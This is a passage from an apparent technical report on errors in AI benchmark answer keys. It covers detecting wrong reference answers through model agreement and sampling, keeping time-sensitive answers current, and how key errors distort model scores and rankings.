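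This is still far above the 3% that Wei and colleagues estimated when they made the benchmark, but the two figures measure different things. Wei and colleagues looked for faults only where a third annotator gave a different answer. Haas and colleagues also removed questions when another source disagreed with the reference answer, even if the reference answer might be right. They kept some other doubtful questions, such as the one about Bhagwati's term, but accepted a wider range of answers.

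An auditor can compare sources for a whole benchmark because a model with web search can do much of the reading. But this won't catch a mistake that the sources copied from one another, and an auditor who discards every question on which sources differ will throw away many that a historian could settle by checking the original record.

### Looking where models contradict the key

The quickest way to find suspicious questions is to look for those where good models agree with one another but not with the key. In a preprint dated December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tried this on 5,406 MMLU questions with twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that on 69 questions all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the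 key's.

MMLU-Redux had already resolved 34 of these questions. Yue and Vance found wrong reference answers in 29 of the other 35 and couldn't resolve the remaining six. The reference answer was wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the two exceptions, one question had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option for the other.

One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone in the United States buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. They were right, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

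*Precision* is the share of flagged questions whose reference answer is wrong. Here it was 100% among the resolved cases, and would be 91% (63 of 69) if the reference answer was right in all six unresolved ones. *Recall* is the share of all wrong reference answers that the method flags. The 5,406 questions included 85 whose reference answers MMLU-Redux had corrected, and the twelve models unanimously contradicted 34 of those. Recall was therefore 40%, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 51%.

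These figures also give a rough estimate of how many errors are left. If the 63 wrong answers are 40% of the total, there are about 157 in all, which is 2.9% of the questions. MMLU-Redux and unanimity together identified 114 of them, so about 43 would still be undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that errors experts notice are no easier for models to catch than other errors, and both are likely to catch obvious mistakes.

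Requiring models to agree unanimously before flagging an answer misses many errors, because a single dissenting model keeps a wrong answer from being flagged. Models that have memorised a benchmark will also repeat its wrong answers. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, some models scored at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, which they took as possible evidence of memorisation.

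An auditor can catch more errors by relaxing the rule. *From Small to Large* (2026) selected 94 medical questions that all twelve of its models had missed and at least eight had answered identically. An AI auditor examined each question without seeing the models' answers, and a second reviewer then tried to defend the key. The reference answer failed both checks in 59 of the 94, or 63%. This figure is less reliable than Yue and Vance's because AI did the audit. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, may have learned some of the same medical errors as the models whose answers it indirectly supported.

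Another approach uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses the whole pattern of scores to estimate how likely a test-taker of a given ability is to get each question right. A wrong reference answer often breaks the usual pattern, because strong models fail the question while weaker ones sometimes match the key by chance. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that 81% of the questions its method flagged were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of those it didn't flag. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, the share was 95%. Even a 3% rate can leave many faulty questions in a large benchmark. If the method flagged 200 questions out of 5,000, it would miss about 144.

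Models agreeing on one particular alternative is a stronger sign of an error in the key than all of them failing the question. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) analyzed the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 questions from a harder version of MMLU. All 37 failed 160 questions, but the paper concludes that the reference answer to these was usually right. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same option against the key, and in six of those seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

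### When the models are all wrong

Models' agreement on a different answer is strong evidence against the reference answer only if the models rarely make the same mistake. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) argues that they often do, because companies train them on overlapping texts and for similar goals.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this with 15 open-weight models that judged whether statements were true. Suppose two models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The share of false statements that both accept is

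p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 10% of false statements and their errors are independent, both accept 1% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for the models' written answers, both accept about 3.3%, more than three times as many. In the worst case, 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false.

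Using models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' true-or-false classifications from their internal activity rather than their text, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models classified as true only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the activity. The sample includes some very small models, so the rates may be lower for the best current models.

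Wrong models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) studied three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. When two models were both wrong according to the key, they picked the same option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with about 26% when the answers were shuffled between questions. Some of that agreement must come from wrong reference answers. On 8.9% of the questions, all the models whose answers could be read gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The paper treats these questions as candidates for human review.

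Treating unanimous disagreement with the key as evidence of an error becomes riskier as the questions get harder. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared sets of eight candidate answers to medical questions with the benchmarks' keys. On three established benchmarks, between 13% and 22% of the unanimous answers contradicted the key. On MedXpertQA, which is written for specialists, the candidates were unanimous on 29% of the questions and contradicted the key on 79% of those, or 23% of all questions. Even if 5% of MedXpertQA's reference answers were wrong and the unanimous answers contradicted all of them, more than three-quarters of the contradictions would be the candidates' mistakes.

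The same reasoning explains why unanimity worked well on MMLU. If 3% of reference answers are wrong and the models unanimously contradict 40% of those, these flags make up 1.2% of the benchmark. On MMLU, the models unanimously contradicted at most six correct reference answers, about 0.1% of the questions, so nearly every flag was justified. On a harder benchmark, the models might all give the same wrong answer to 2% of the correctly keyed questions. Precision would then drop to 38%, although the method would catch as many errors.

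*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) goes further and warns that agreement on an option other than the recorded one "is not evidence of a label error". It gives the example of three suspicious questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where independent evidence showed a wrong label for only one. The warning is too strong, since agreement on MMLU was very good evidence, but the paper is right that the number of flagged questions shouldn't be reported as an error rate.

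Models can also make the same mistake because of the input an evaluator gives them. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four models look for certain debt terms in 15,600 annual reports by American companies. About one in twenty of the reports that all four marked as lacking such a term contained one. Gun traced all 16 misses in the sample to instructions or text selections that the models shared. An auditor who sends twelve models the same truncated question could likewise get the same wrong answer from all of them.

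One remedy is to challenge the models' unanimous answers before asking a person to review them. *Unanimously Wrong* tested this by searching for evidence against each unanimous answer and asking the question again with that evidence included. The models changed 14% to 26.5% of their wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of their correct ones. This helps an auditor decide which questions to review first, but it doesn't replace the review, because the models kept most of their wrong answers.

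### How many questions to check

A random sample avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on models to find the errors. To estimate an error rate p within a margin d, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

questions. For a rate of 3% and a margin of one percentage point, this gives 3.84 × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.0001, or 1,118 questions. A smaller key requires fewer, since the sample then covers more of it. A higher error rate requires more, so an auditor who has no idea of the rate should start with a pilot sample.

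| Error rate and margin | Very large key | 4,326 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, within 1 point | 1,118 | 889 | 529 |
| 6%, within 1 point | 2,167 | 1,444 | 685 |
| 3%, within half a point | 4,472 | 2,200 | 818 |

Combining the sample with model disagreement reduces the work. Suppose a key has as many questions as SimpleQA, 4,326, and about 130 of its reference answers (3%) are wrong. An audit could go as follows:

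1. Give every question to models from several companies and set aside those on which they all agree against the key. If this works as well as it did on MMLU, it yields about 57 questions, 52 of them with wrong reference answers.
2. Draw a random sample from the other 4,269 questions. Only about 1.8% of these have wrong reference answers, so 594 are enough for a margin of one point.
3. Add 100 sound questions with planted wrong answers, and shuffle everything together so that reviewers can't tell why they are seeing a question.
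4. Have two qualified people answer each question without seeing the reference answer, using sources that don't depend on each other. A third person compares their answers with the key and records whether the reference answer is wrong, the question is unclear, or the sources conflict.
5. Add the errors among the flagged questions to the number that the sample implies for the rest.

If the reviewers find 52 wrong answers among the flagged questions and 11 in the sample, the estimate is 52 + (11 / 594) × 4,269, or about 131 wrong answers, 3.0% of the key. The reviewers would have checked 651 of the original questions instead of 889. On a harder benchmark, where the models might also contradict 2% of the sound reference answers, the reviewers would check about 740 questions, still fewer than 889.

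To estimate how many errors the reviewers miss, an auditor can plant 100 wrong answers in the key before the review. If the reviewers catch 80 of them, the real number of errors is probably about a quarter higher than the number they found, so an estimated error rate of 3% becomes about 3.8%. The planted errors should be plausible, such as a date from the wrong edition of a reference book, because reviewers will catch absurd ones more often than real errors.

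Fixing the 63 errors from this example would still leave about 67 wrong answers, or 1.5% of the key. Anyone who publishes the corrected version should report the remaining error rate along with the number of repairs.

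## Keeping the answers up to date

An audit shows how accurate an answer key was on the day of the audit, but some correct answers later become wrong. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SelfAware, a question set released in 2023. One question asks which country has the most people, and the reference answer is China. The correct answer is now India, so a model with up-to-date knowledge is marked wrong. SelfAware took many of its questions from older datasets, so this answer may date from before 2023.

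Scientific answers can also go out of date. Until September 2026, an answer key could correctly list the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether smooth three-dimensional fluid motion can break down, as unsolved. On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a computer-checked proof that it can. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), this was one of six remaining problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Any reference answer that gave the number of unsolved Millennium Prize Problems therefore went out of date the same day.

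When to change such an answer depends on the exact question. Scientific American explained that the proof solved the problem as written, but that many experts had imagined the problem without the outside force the proof uses. The prize will take longer, because the institute's rules require publication in an approved outlet and then a waiting period (TVP World, *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*). The September proof therefore changes the answer to a question about the problem as written, but not to questions about fluids with no outside force or about who has won the prize.

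Even answers about past events can change. In January 2023 the US National Hurricane Center lowered the death toll of Hurricane Katrina from an estimated 1,833 to 1,392, more than 17 years after the storm.

### Measuring drift in five benchmarks

Jiang and colleagues tested how often this happens in five popular benchmarks: TriviaQA, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions, each with a supporting passage), Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google), TruthfulQA and SelfAware. They worked in three steps:

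1. A language model, Qwen2.5-14B, picked out the time-sensitive questions. It judged each question three times, and the majority verdict counted. On 150 questions that people also labelled, it found every time-sensitive one and was right 90% of the time overall.
2. A search program looked up the current answers on July 18 and 19, 2025. It tried Wikipedia first, which supplied 22.3% of the answers. For the rest it split the question into smaller ones and searched Google up to 15 times, until Qwen judged the evidence sufficient.
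3. Eight models answered the questions, and a language model decided which answers stated the same fact.

For each of the *n* time-sensitive questions, let *k* be the reference answer in the key, *c* the current answer that the search found, and *m* the model's answer. The three measures are:

- Dataset Drift Score = (number of questions where *k* ≠ *c*) / *n*
- Evaluation Misleading Rate = (number where *m* = *c* and *m* ≠ *k*) / *n*
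- Temporal Alignment Gap = (number where *m* = *c*) / *n* − (number where *m* = *k*) / *n*

The drift score describes only the answer key. The misleading rate is how often a model loses credit for a current answer, and the gap is the rate at which the model matches the current answer minus the rate at which it matches the key. On Natural Questions, for instance, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini matched the current answer 36.97% of the time and the key 23.93% of the time, a gap of 13.04 points. Its misleading rate was 24.06%.

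The published drift scores range from 24.19% to 63.78%, but these are shares of the time-sensitive questions only. Multiplying them by the share of questions that are time-sensitive gives the outdated share of each whole benchmark:

| Benchmark | Questions | Time-sensitive | Published drift score | Outdated share of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 2.22% | 37.05% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 13.76% | 63.78% | 8.8% |
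| Natural Questions | 7,830 | 10.19% | 24.19% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 19.58% | 36.88% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2,475 | 11.15% | 28.26% | 3.2% |

A peer reviewer made this calculation and asked that the paper state openly how small some of the results were. Jiang and colleagues replied that the calculation underestimates the bias, because the errors arise only among time-sensitive questions. The reviewer was right about scores on a whole benchmark. A model loses a point to an outdated answer only if it gives the current one, so the share of unfair grades must be even smaller than the percentages in the last column. For GPT-4o-mini, that share was about 4.5% of TruthfulQA and 0.4% of TriviaQA. The larger percentages matter to someone who uses the time-sensitive questions to test current knowledge.

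### Problems with the drift scores

BoolQ's drift score of 63.78% is too high to be believable. An answer key made from coin flips would disagree with the current answers only about half the time, so this score would mean that the real key had become less accurate than random guessing.

The models' results show that it can't be right. On BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, GPT-4o-mini matched both the key and the current answer 60.67% of the time, only the current answer 17.11% of the time, and only the key 12.66% of the time. The key was therefore still current on at least 60.67% of these questions, so drift can't exceed 39.33%. The key was out of date wherever the model matched only one of the two, so drift was at least 29.77%, and exactly that if the model always answered yes or no. The same calculation gives between 26% and 28.5% for the other seven models. BoolQ's drift was therefore probably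 about 30% of the time-sensitive questions, or 4% of the whole benchmark.

The likely cause is a copying mistake. The published drift scores for BoolQ and Natural Questions match, to two decimal places, the shares of current answers that Qwen2.5-14B gave on those benchmarks. The Natural Questions score also seems too low, since GPT-4o-mini's results imply drift of at least 35%. However, open-ended answers are harder to match than yes-or-no answers. The scores for TriviaQA and TruthfulQA pass this check, and SelfAware's is off by only about a point.

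Search errors also affect all five scores. Three people reviewed 105 retrieved answers and found 89.52% of them right. If the other 10.48% all disagreed with reference answers that were still correct, TruthfulQA's real drift would be (36.88 − 10.48) / (100 − 10.48), or 29.5%, instead of 36.88%. The paper describes this review both as a check of whether the answers were factually correct and as a check of whether they reflected the search results. The second check would measure grounding, so an answer taken faithfully from an old web page would pass. This is a real risk because Qwen was told to accept evidence that was not the most recent. An old page could also agree with an outdated reference answer and hide drift.

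The drift score also counts answers that were wrong from the beginning, since it compares the answer key only with current facts. In their reply to the reviewer, Jiang and colleagues cite a BoolQ question about whether people have to pay to use ITV Hub, a British streaming service. The reference answer is yes, but viewers can now watch free with adverts. The question's passage describes a paid subscription for watching *without* adverts, which suggests that the ordinary service was already free. If so, the answer was a misreading in 2019, not a correct answer that became outdated.

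The eight models were small or inexpensive, and none was released after autumn 2024. Newer models have learned from more recent text and can often search the web, so they should give current answers more often and lose more credit where the answer key is outdated. Among the Qwen models that Jiang and colleagues compared, the larger ones agreed more with current facts. The misleading rates in the study are probably too low for today's best models, though the number of outdated answers in the key limits how many points a model can lose this way.

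### Outdated passages

An outdated passage can make a model's answer outdated too. Without BoolQ's passages, GPT-4o-mini agreed with current facts more than with BoolQ's answer key, by 4.44 points. With the passages, it agreed with the key more than with current facts, by 14.89 points. Seven of the eight models moved towards the key when given the passages, while Llama 2 hardly changed.

BoolQ is a reading test, so a model that follows an old passage is doing what the test requires, although Jiang and colleagues conclude that such passages mislead models. The old passage is not a problem if the evaluator reports the result as grounding. It is a problem if the evaluator reports the result as factuality, or updates the answer but leaves the old passage in place. In the second case, the model would have to contradict the passage to score a point.

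Supporting documents can also move or disappear. *Still Fresh?* (2026) compared copies of software documentation and code from October 2024 and October 2025. The main collection for LangChain, a toolkit for building applications with language models, shrank from 11,037 documents to 3,628. Its share of the documents that supported the test answers fell from 50.9% to 24.8%, as other collections supplied more. An answer can therefore remain correct after the link to its supporting document stops working.

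### Timeless and time-anchored questions

The easiest way to keep answers up to date is to ask only questions whose answers should never change, as SimpleQA's rules require. These answers need almost no maintenance, but the restriction excludes officeholders, prices and benefit rates, which people often ask about and which Full Fact's timeliness criterion is meant to cover. It also relies on the question writer to predict what will change. For example, a writer in 2022 could reasonably have considered Hurricane Katrina's death toll settled, but it was later revised.

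Another option is to write a date into the question. The answer to "Which country had the most people in 2020?" will always be China. Dated questions let an answer key cover subjects that change, but a model can answer this one correctly and still name China as the most populous country today, although India has overtaken it.

The date also has to be precise enough. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tells models to answer as of a stated year and to read words like "current" and "latest" as referring to that year. A year is precise enough for annual figures, but not for a question about who is Britain's prime minister, since three people held the office in 2022. For financial questions, even a day can be ambiguous. *LiveSearch* (2026), a benchmark that gets its answers from financial data providers, ran its questions about American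 shares on Monday, September 14, 2026, using data up to the previous Friday, the last settled trading day. The question has to specify whether its date refers to when somebody asks it or to the period the figure describes.

### Re-checking and expiry dates

Somebody has to recheck the answer to an undated question from time to time. Jiang and colleagues estimate that looking up all 798 time-sensitive items in Natural Questions cost $49.53, about six cents each. Repeating this every week would cost about $2,600 a year, which most research groups can afford.

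If the search is wrong 10% of the time, replacing every reference answer automatically would put about 80 wrong answers into the key. A better method is to use the search to find possible changes and have a person check them. The checking takes more work than the search. If 35% of the retrieved answers differ from the key, the reviewer would have to check about 280 questions in the first round. Later rounds should be shorter, because the reviewer can skip differences that someone has already investigated.

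How often to check depends on how fast the answers change. If they change unpredictably, once every *T* years on average, the share that has become outdated *t* years after a check is

1 − e<sup>−t/T</sup>.

If answers stay correct for four years on average, about 2% of them are outdated after a month, 6% after three months and 22% after a year. A quarterly check would keep the answer key for such questions reasonably current, but a yearly one would not.

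*How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts 4,031 questions into twelve classes by how soon the answer is expected to change, from within an hour to never. A language model assigned the classes, and its choices were 76% accurate in a review by graduate students. For 1,121 of the questions, or 28%, how soon the answer changes depends on circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table, for example, can change every few hours during the Games but stays the same between them, so rechecking at a fixed interval would either miss changes during the Games or waste checks afterward.

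An expiry date handles such cases better, because the evaluator can tie it to an event. FreshQA, a set of 600 questions introduced in 2023 whose maintainers revise the answers, has a field for the next review. For a question about the first female president of the United States, the recorded answer is that there has never been one, and the review date is November 7, 2028, the next presidential election. The answer could still change earlier if a female vice president took over. Many other FreshQA questions have only "occasionally" in this field, including one whose answer is that the mathematical problem P versus NP remains open, since nobody can predict when a proof will come.

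When a question expires, the evaluator should stop scoring it until somebody has checked the answer. This avoids grading models against outdated answers, but the answer key shrinks if nobody checks the expired questions.

### Live benchmarks

FreshQA is a live benchmark, designed so that the questions stay the same while the answers are updated. Its maintainers promise on the project page, FreshLLMs, to update it every week or on request, and they ask readers to report mistakes. ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, lists FreshQA versions dated from February 26, 2024 to May 6, 2025. Most are a week apart, but there are none between December 18, 2024 and February 3, 2025. A later copy includes facts from September 2025. The benchmark is still in use, for example in *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (2026), which tested five models on 500 of its questions. Continued use doesn't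 mean the answers are current, so an evaluator should check the date of the copy.

Because FreshQA's questions stay the same, models can learn many of the answers. In *LIVENEWSBENCH*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, without searching, correctly answered 74.3% of the questions and 46.8% of the 154 fast-changing ones. This makes FreshQA a weak test of whether a model can search, but it isn't evidence that the reference answers are wrong.

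*RealTime QA* (2022) replaces the questions instead. Each week it collected about 30 multiple-choice questions from news quizzes by CNN, The Week and USA Today. In August 2025 its project page still announced weekly rounds, with GPT-3 and T5 as the models to beat. Both models were years out of date by then, and the announcement doesn't show that anyone still runs the rounds. Stanford AIMS's catalogue entry, *RealTime QA*, lists 7,877 items and marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models.

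Zhang and colleagues' LiveNewsBench also draws its questions from the news, but a language model writes them. The first release cost about $700 and contained more than 1,100 questions, including 340 for testing. The team promises new questions every quarter and avoids any whose answers may change, so the benchmark can stay current without anyone updating old answers.

The saving comes partly from using less human labour. A person reviewed questions that had passed the automatic checks until 200 were accepted, and rejected about 15%. An outside researcher who reviewed 100 of those decisions rejected 19%. Evaluators who want reliable answers should therefore use the human-checked questions. Zhang and colleagues promise to update these for at least two years if there is enough interest.

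*LiveSearch* goes furthest by storing each question as a program that fetches the latest value. Between September 14 and 16, 2026, the value changed at least once for 77 of its 109 questions. Rounding hid one of these changes, so 76 reference answers changed. A human team would struggle to keep up with that by hand. But the method only works where a provider publishes the value in a form a program can read, and any mistakes the provider makes end up in the answer key. An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret, because the value may have stayed the same or the program may have fetched an old one. Storing the period each value describes helps to tell these cases apart.

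### Comparing scores from different months

A changing answer key makes it hard to tell whether models are improving. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, and the answers to 40 of them change between March and September. A model without web search scores 70% in March, with all 40 of those questions right. In September it gives the same replies and scores 62%. A newer model that scores 66% in September looks worse than the old one did in March, although it does better on the September key.

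Saving dated versions of the answer key, along with the model's replies, lets an evaluator see why grades changed. If the evaluator grades the March replies with both the March key and the September key, any differences come from the key. But the model's score should be based on the key from the day it replied, because a model that searched the web in March may have correctly found answers that were out of date by September.

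The fairest way to compare two models is to test both on the same day against that day's answer key. If the older model is no longer available, the evaluator can compare them on the 460 questions whose answers did not change. This removes the difference caused by the key, but also the questions that best test current knowledge. When a benchmark replaces all its questions, as LiveNewsBench does, two releases may have no questions in common. The evaluator can then run a few unchanged open-weight models, with the same search tool, on both releases. If all of them score five points lower on the new release, it is probably harder.

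FreshQA's maintainers save a complete copy of the dataset for each date, which is simple and makes old results easy to reproduce. A more compact method is to record when each answer became true, when it stopped being true, when it was last checked, and where the evidence is archived. An evaluator can then rebuild the answer key for any day. For example, "unsolved" would remain the correct answer to the original Navier–Stokes question for a model tested in August 2026, but not for one tested in October.

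The record should also separate updates from corrections. If the world changed, the old answer was right for its time and should stay in the old versions. If the answer was always wrong, as it seems to have been for ITV Hub, the maintainer should correct every earlier version and regrade the saved replies. Katrina's death toll is harder to classify because the revision corrected a mistake about 2005, but a model trained in 2022 could not have learned the new figure. An evaluator checking whether the model's answers are true should treat the revision as a correction, while one measuring how well the model learned the information available at the time should keep the old answer for that model.

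## How reference errors change scores and rankings

Most answer keys in use contain some wrong or outdated answers, because audits miss some errors and corrections come late. How much these errors change a model's score depends on how many there are and how often the model gives the same wrong answers.

### A formula for the measured score

Suppose a share *e* of the reference answers is wrong (the key error rate), and the model answers a share *a* of the other questions correctly. On a question with a wrong reference answer, the model earns a point only if it gives that same wrong answer, which happens with probability *m*. Its measured accuracy is

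A = a(1 − e) + em.

If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will match none of those and score 97%. A model can score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the reference.

Wrong reference answers usually lower a model's score, but they can also raise it. If a share *e* of the reference answers are wrong, and the model gives the true answer on a share *t* of those questions and repeats the reference's mistake on a share *m*, its measured score differs from its real accuracy by *e*(*m* − *t*). When 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that is always right loses three points. A model that repeats the mistake on 60% of those questions and gives the true answer on 20% gains 1.2 points.

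### When a worse model comes out ahead

For two models tested on the same key, the gap between their scores is

A₁ − A₂ = (a₁ − a₂)(1 − e) + e(m₁ − m₂).

If both models repeat the key's mistakes equally often, the second term is zero. The errors then narrow the gap slightly, but the better model stays ahead. With a key error rate of 5%, a lead of 2 points shrinks to 1.9.

Reference errors can reverse the ranking of two models if one repeats more of the wrong reference answers than the other. Suppose 5% of the reference answers are wrong. One model is right on 98% of the questions with correct reference answers and never repeats a wrong reference answer, so it scores 93.1%. Another is right on only 96% of those questions but repeats half of the wrong reference answers, so it scores 93.7%.

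The weaker model scores higher than the stronger one when its *m* is greater by more than (a₁ − a₂)(1 − e)/e, which is 38 percentage points in this example. Since the two models' values of *m* can't differ by more than 100 points, a key with 5% errors can't overturn a lead of more than 5.3 points on the correctly keyed questions.

Lucky guesses alone can't reverse a ranking. On a question with four options, a weak model will sometimes happen to pick the wrong option recorded in the key. But if its mistakes are spread evenly over the three false options, *m* is only (1 − a)/3, and the measured score still rises with *a* as long as fewer than three-quarters of the reference answers are wrong. Apart from sampling luck, a weaker model can overtake a better one only if it favours the particular mistakes in the key.

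A model might give the same wrong answer as the reference because it memorised the benchmark, or because it learned from the same mistaken source as the person who wrote the answer. The type of error helps distinguish these causes. If somebody copied the wrong letter from a textbook's answer list, the mistake probably exists only in the benchmark, and a model that repeats many such mistakes has probably seen the test. A wrong date from Wikipedia is weaker evidence of memorisation, because the model could have read it there. Keeping the questions private prevents memorisation, but the model can still learn the error from a shared source.

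*m* can be large in practice. Guo's ImageNet figures imply that a single older model matched about 37% of the wrong labels.

### Scores before and after correction

Gema and colleagues compared ten models' scores on the five MMLU subjects they considered most affected by errors, before and after removing the faulty questions. In virology, where 57 of the 100 questions they reviewed were faulty, scores rose from between 55% and 60% to between 86% and 93%. The formula also gives a rough estimate of how often each model matched the key on the faulty questions:

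| Model | All virology questions | Sound questions only | Implied match with the key on faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 60% | 86% | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 91% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 93% | 30% |

GPT-4 scored lowest of the ten models on the questions without errors, but it scored higher than Llama on the full set because it matched the answer key more often on the faulty questions. The formula predicts this reversal, though some of the faulty questions were unclear rather than paired with a wrong answer.

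Gema and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first after the correction, but this exaggerates the change because the two ranks come from different lists. The 16th place is from HELM, a leaderboard with many more models, and the first place is from a list of ten. Among those ten, Llama rose from eighth to a four-way tie for first. Only 43 questions were sound, so one more correct answer was enough to move a model from fifth place to first.

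In another example, GPT-4's score on human sexuality fell from 91% to 43% after the faulty questions were removed. Errors in the answer key can't explain this drop. Even if 57 of 100 questions had been faulty, a model that missed only nine of the 100 would have scored at least 79% on the remaining 43. The two scores probably come from runs with different prompts or different handling of refusals.

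Virology is also an extreme case. If one model's *m* is 10 percentage points higher than another's, this offsets a 13-point deficit on the sound virology questions. Across MMLU as a whole, where roughly 3% of the reference answers are wrong, the same difference offsets a deficit of only about 0.3 points. Errors in MMLU's key can therefore greatly change the ranking in the subjects with the most errors, but they can change the overall order only of models whose scores are nearly equal.

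Humanity's Last Exam has many more errors, so correcting it had a larger effect. Zhai and colleagues give these scores for seven models on its text-only questions:

| Model | Full set, original | Full set, corrected | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
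| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The repaired questions here are those whose wording or reference answer changed. They must make up about 26% of the full set, because for five of the seven models the gain on the full set is almost exactly 26% of the gain on the repaired questions.

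Correcting the answer key did not change the models' ranking on the full set, but it shrank some gaps considerably. DeepSeek trailed Qwen by 5.1 points on the original key and by 1.8 on the corrected one. On the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third to first, replacing Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator using the original key would have identified the best model overall but misjudged its lead.

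The corrected scores may be slightly too high. Judging from the figures, Grok answered 24% of the unchanged questions correctly but 43% of the repaired ones. This may be partly because adversarial selection lets in easy questions whose reference answers are wrong. But Zhai and colleagues also used models' answers as evidence, which could have biased the new reference answers towards what models tend to say. The unchanged questions probably also include many that the team marked as uncertain, and some of those may still have wrong reference answers. The Alibaba team's repairs show no sign of favouring its own model, Qwen, whose gain on the repaired questions was the median of the seven.

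Removing faulty questions can also leave scores almost unchanged. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the makers finalized the benchmark in April 2025 after removing errors reported through a bounty programme and questions that were easy to look up. Models' scores stayed similar. FutureHouse's audit three months later still found many doubtful answers, so the stable scores were little evidence that the key was sound. Models had scored below 10% when the benchmark first appeared, and wrong keys barely lower the score of a model that knows few of the answers. If a model is right on 10% of the correctly keyed questions and *m* is zero, halving the key error rate from 20% to 10% raises its score only from 8% to 9%.

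### Why errors matter more as models improve

The share of a model's apparent failures that come from the key is

e(1 − m) / (1 − A).

With a key error rate of 3% and *m* at zero, this share rises quickly as the model gets better:

| Accuracy on correctly keyed questions | Measured score | Share of apparent failures due to the key |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58.2% | 7% |
| 90% | 87.3% | 24% |
| 97% | 94.1% | 51% |
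| 99% | 96.0% | 76% |

Most of the failures recorded for the model in the first row are real mistakes, but three out of four apparent mistakes by the model in the last row are correct answers. Vendrow and colleagues found a similar pattern in older benchmarks.

The errors also make progress look smaller. When a model's accuracy on the correctly keyed questions rises from 97% to 99%, its real mistakes on those questions fall by two-thirds, but its apparent failures across the whole set fall by only a third, from 5.9% to 4.0%.

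On a small benchmark, a few wrong reference answers can decide the ranking. GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science questions, has 198 questions, so each is worth about half a percentage point. If two models answer nearly every question correctly, one can rank first because it gave the same wrong answer as the reference on a single question.

On September 17, 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a copy of Humanity's Last Exam that it keeps correcting. Scale Labs says researchers can move to it once the best models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original. The leading model on Scale's leaderboard for the original scores 54.8%. If 18% of all the reference answers were wrong, the rate that the makers' own review found in biology, chemistry and health, the ceiling would be 82%, and the leader would already be right on about 67% of the questions with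 correct reference answers.

### AA-Omniscience and penalties for wrong answers

Some benchmarks subtract points for wrong answers, which increases the effect of errors in the key on scores. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models, argued that grading without a penalty rewards models, and the companies that train them, for attempting every question. Its 6,000-question benchmark, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), therefore adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for an incorrect answer, and gives nothing for declining. Scores range from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right gets zero.

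Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score in the original paper, 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* shows that the best score on the same version had reached 44 by September 2026. The company has since replaced that version with a harder one, version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that it removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and updated questions that were ambiguous or had errors. Most models score lower on version 1.1, so a lower score there doesn't mean that a model got worse.

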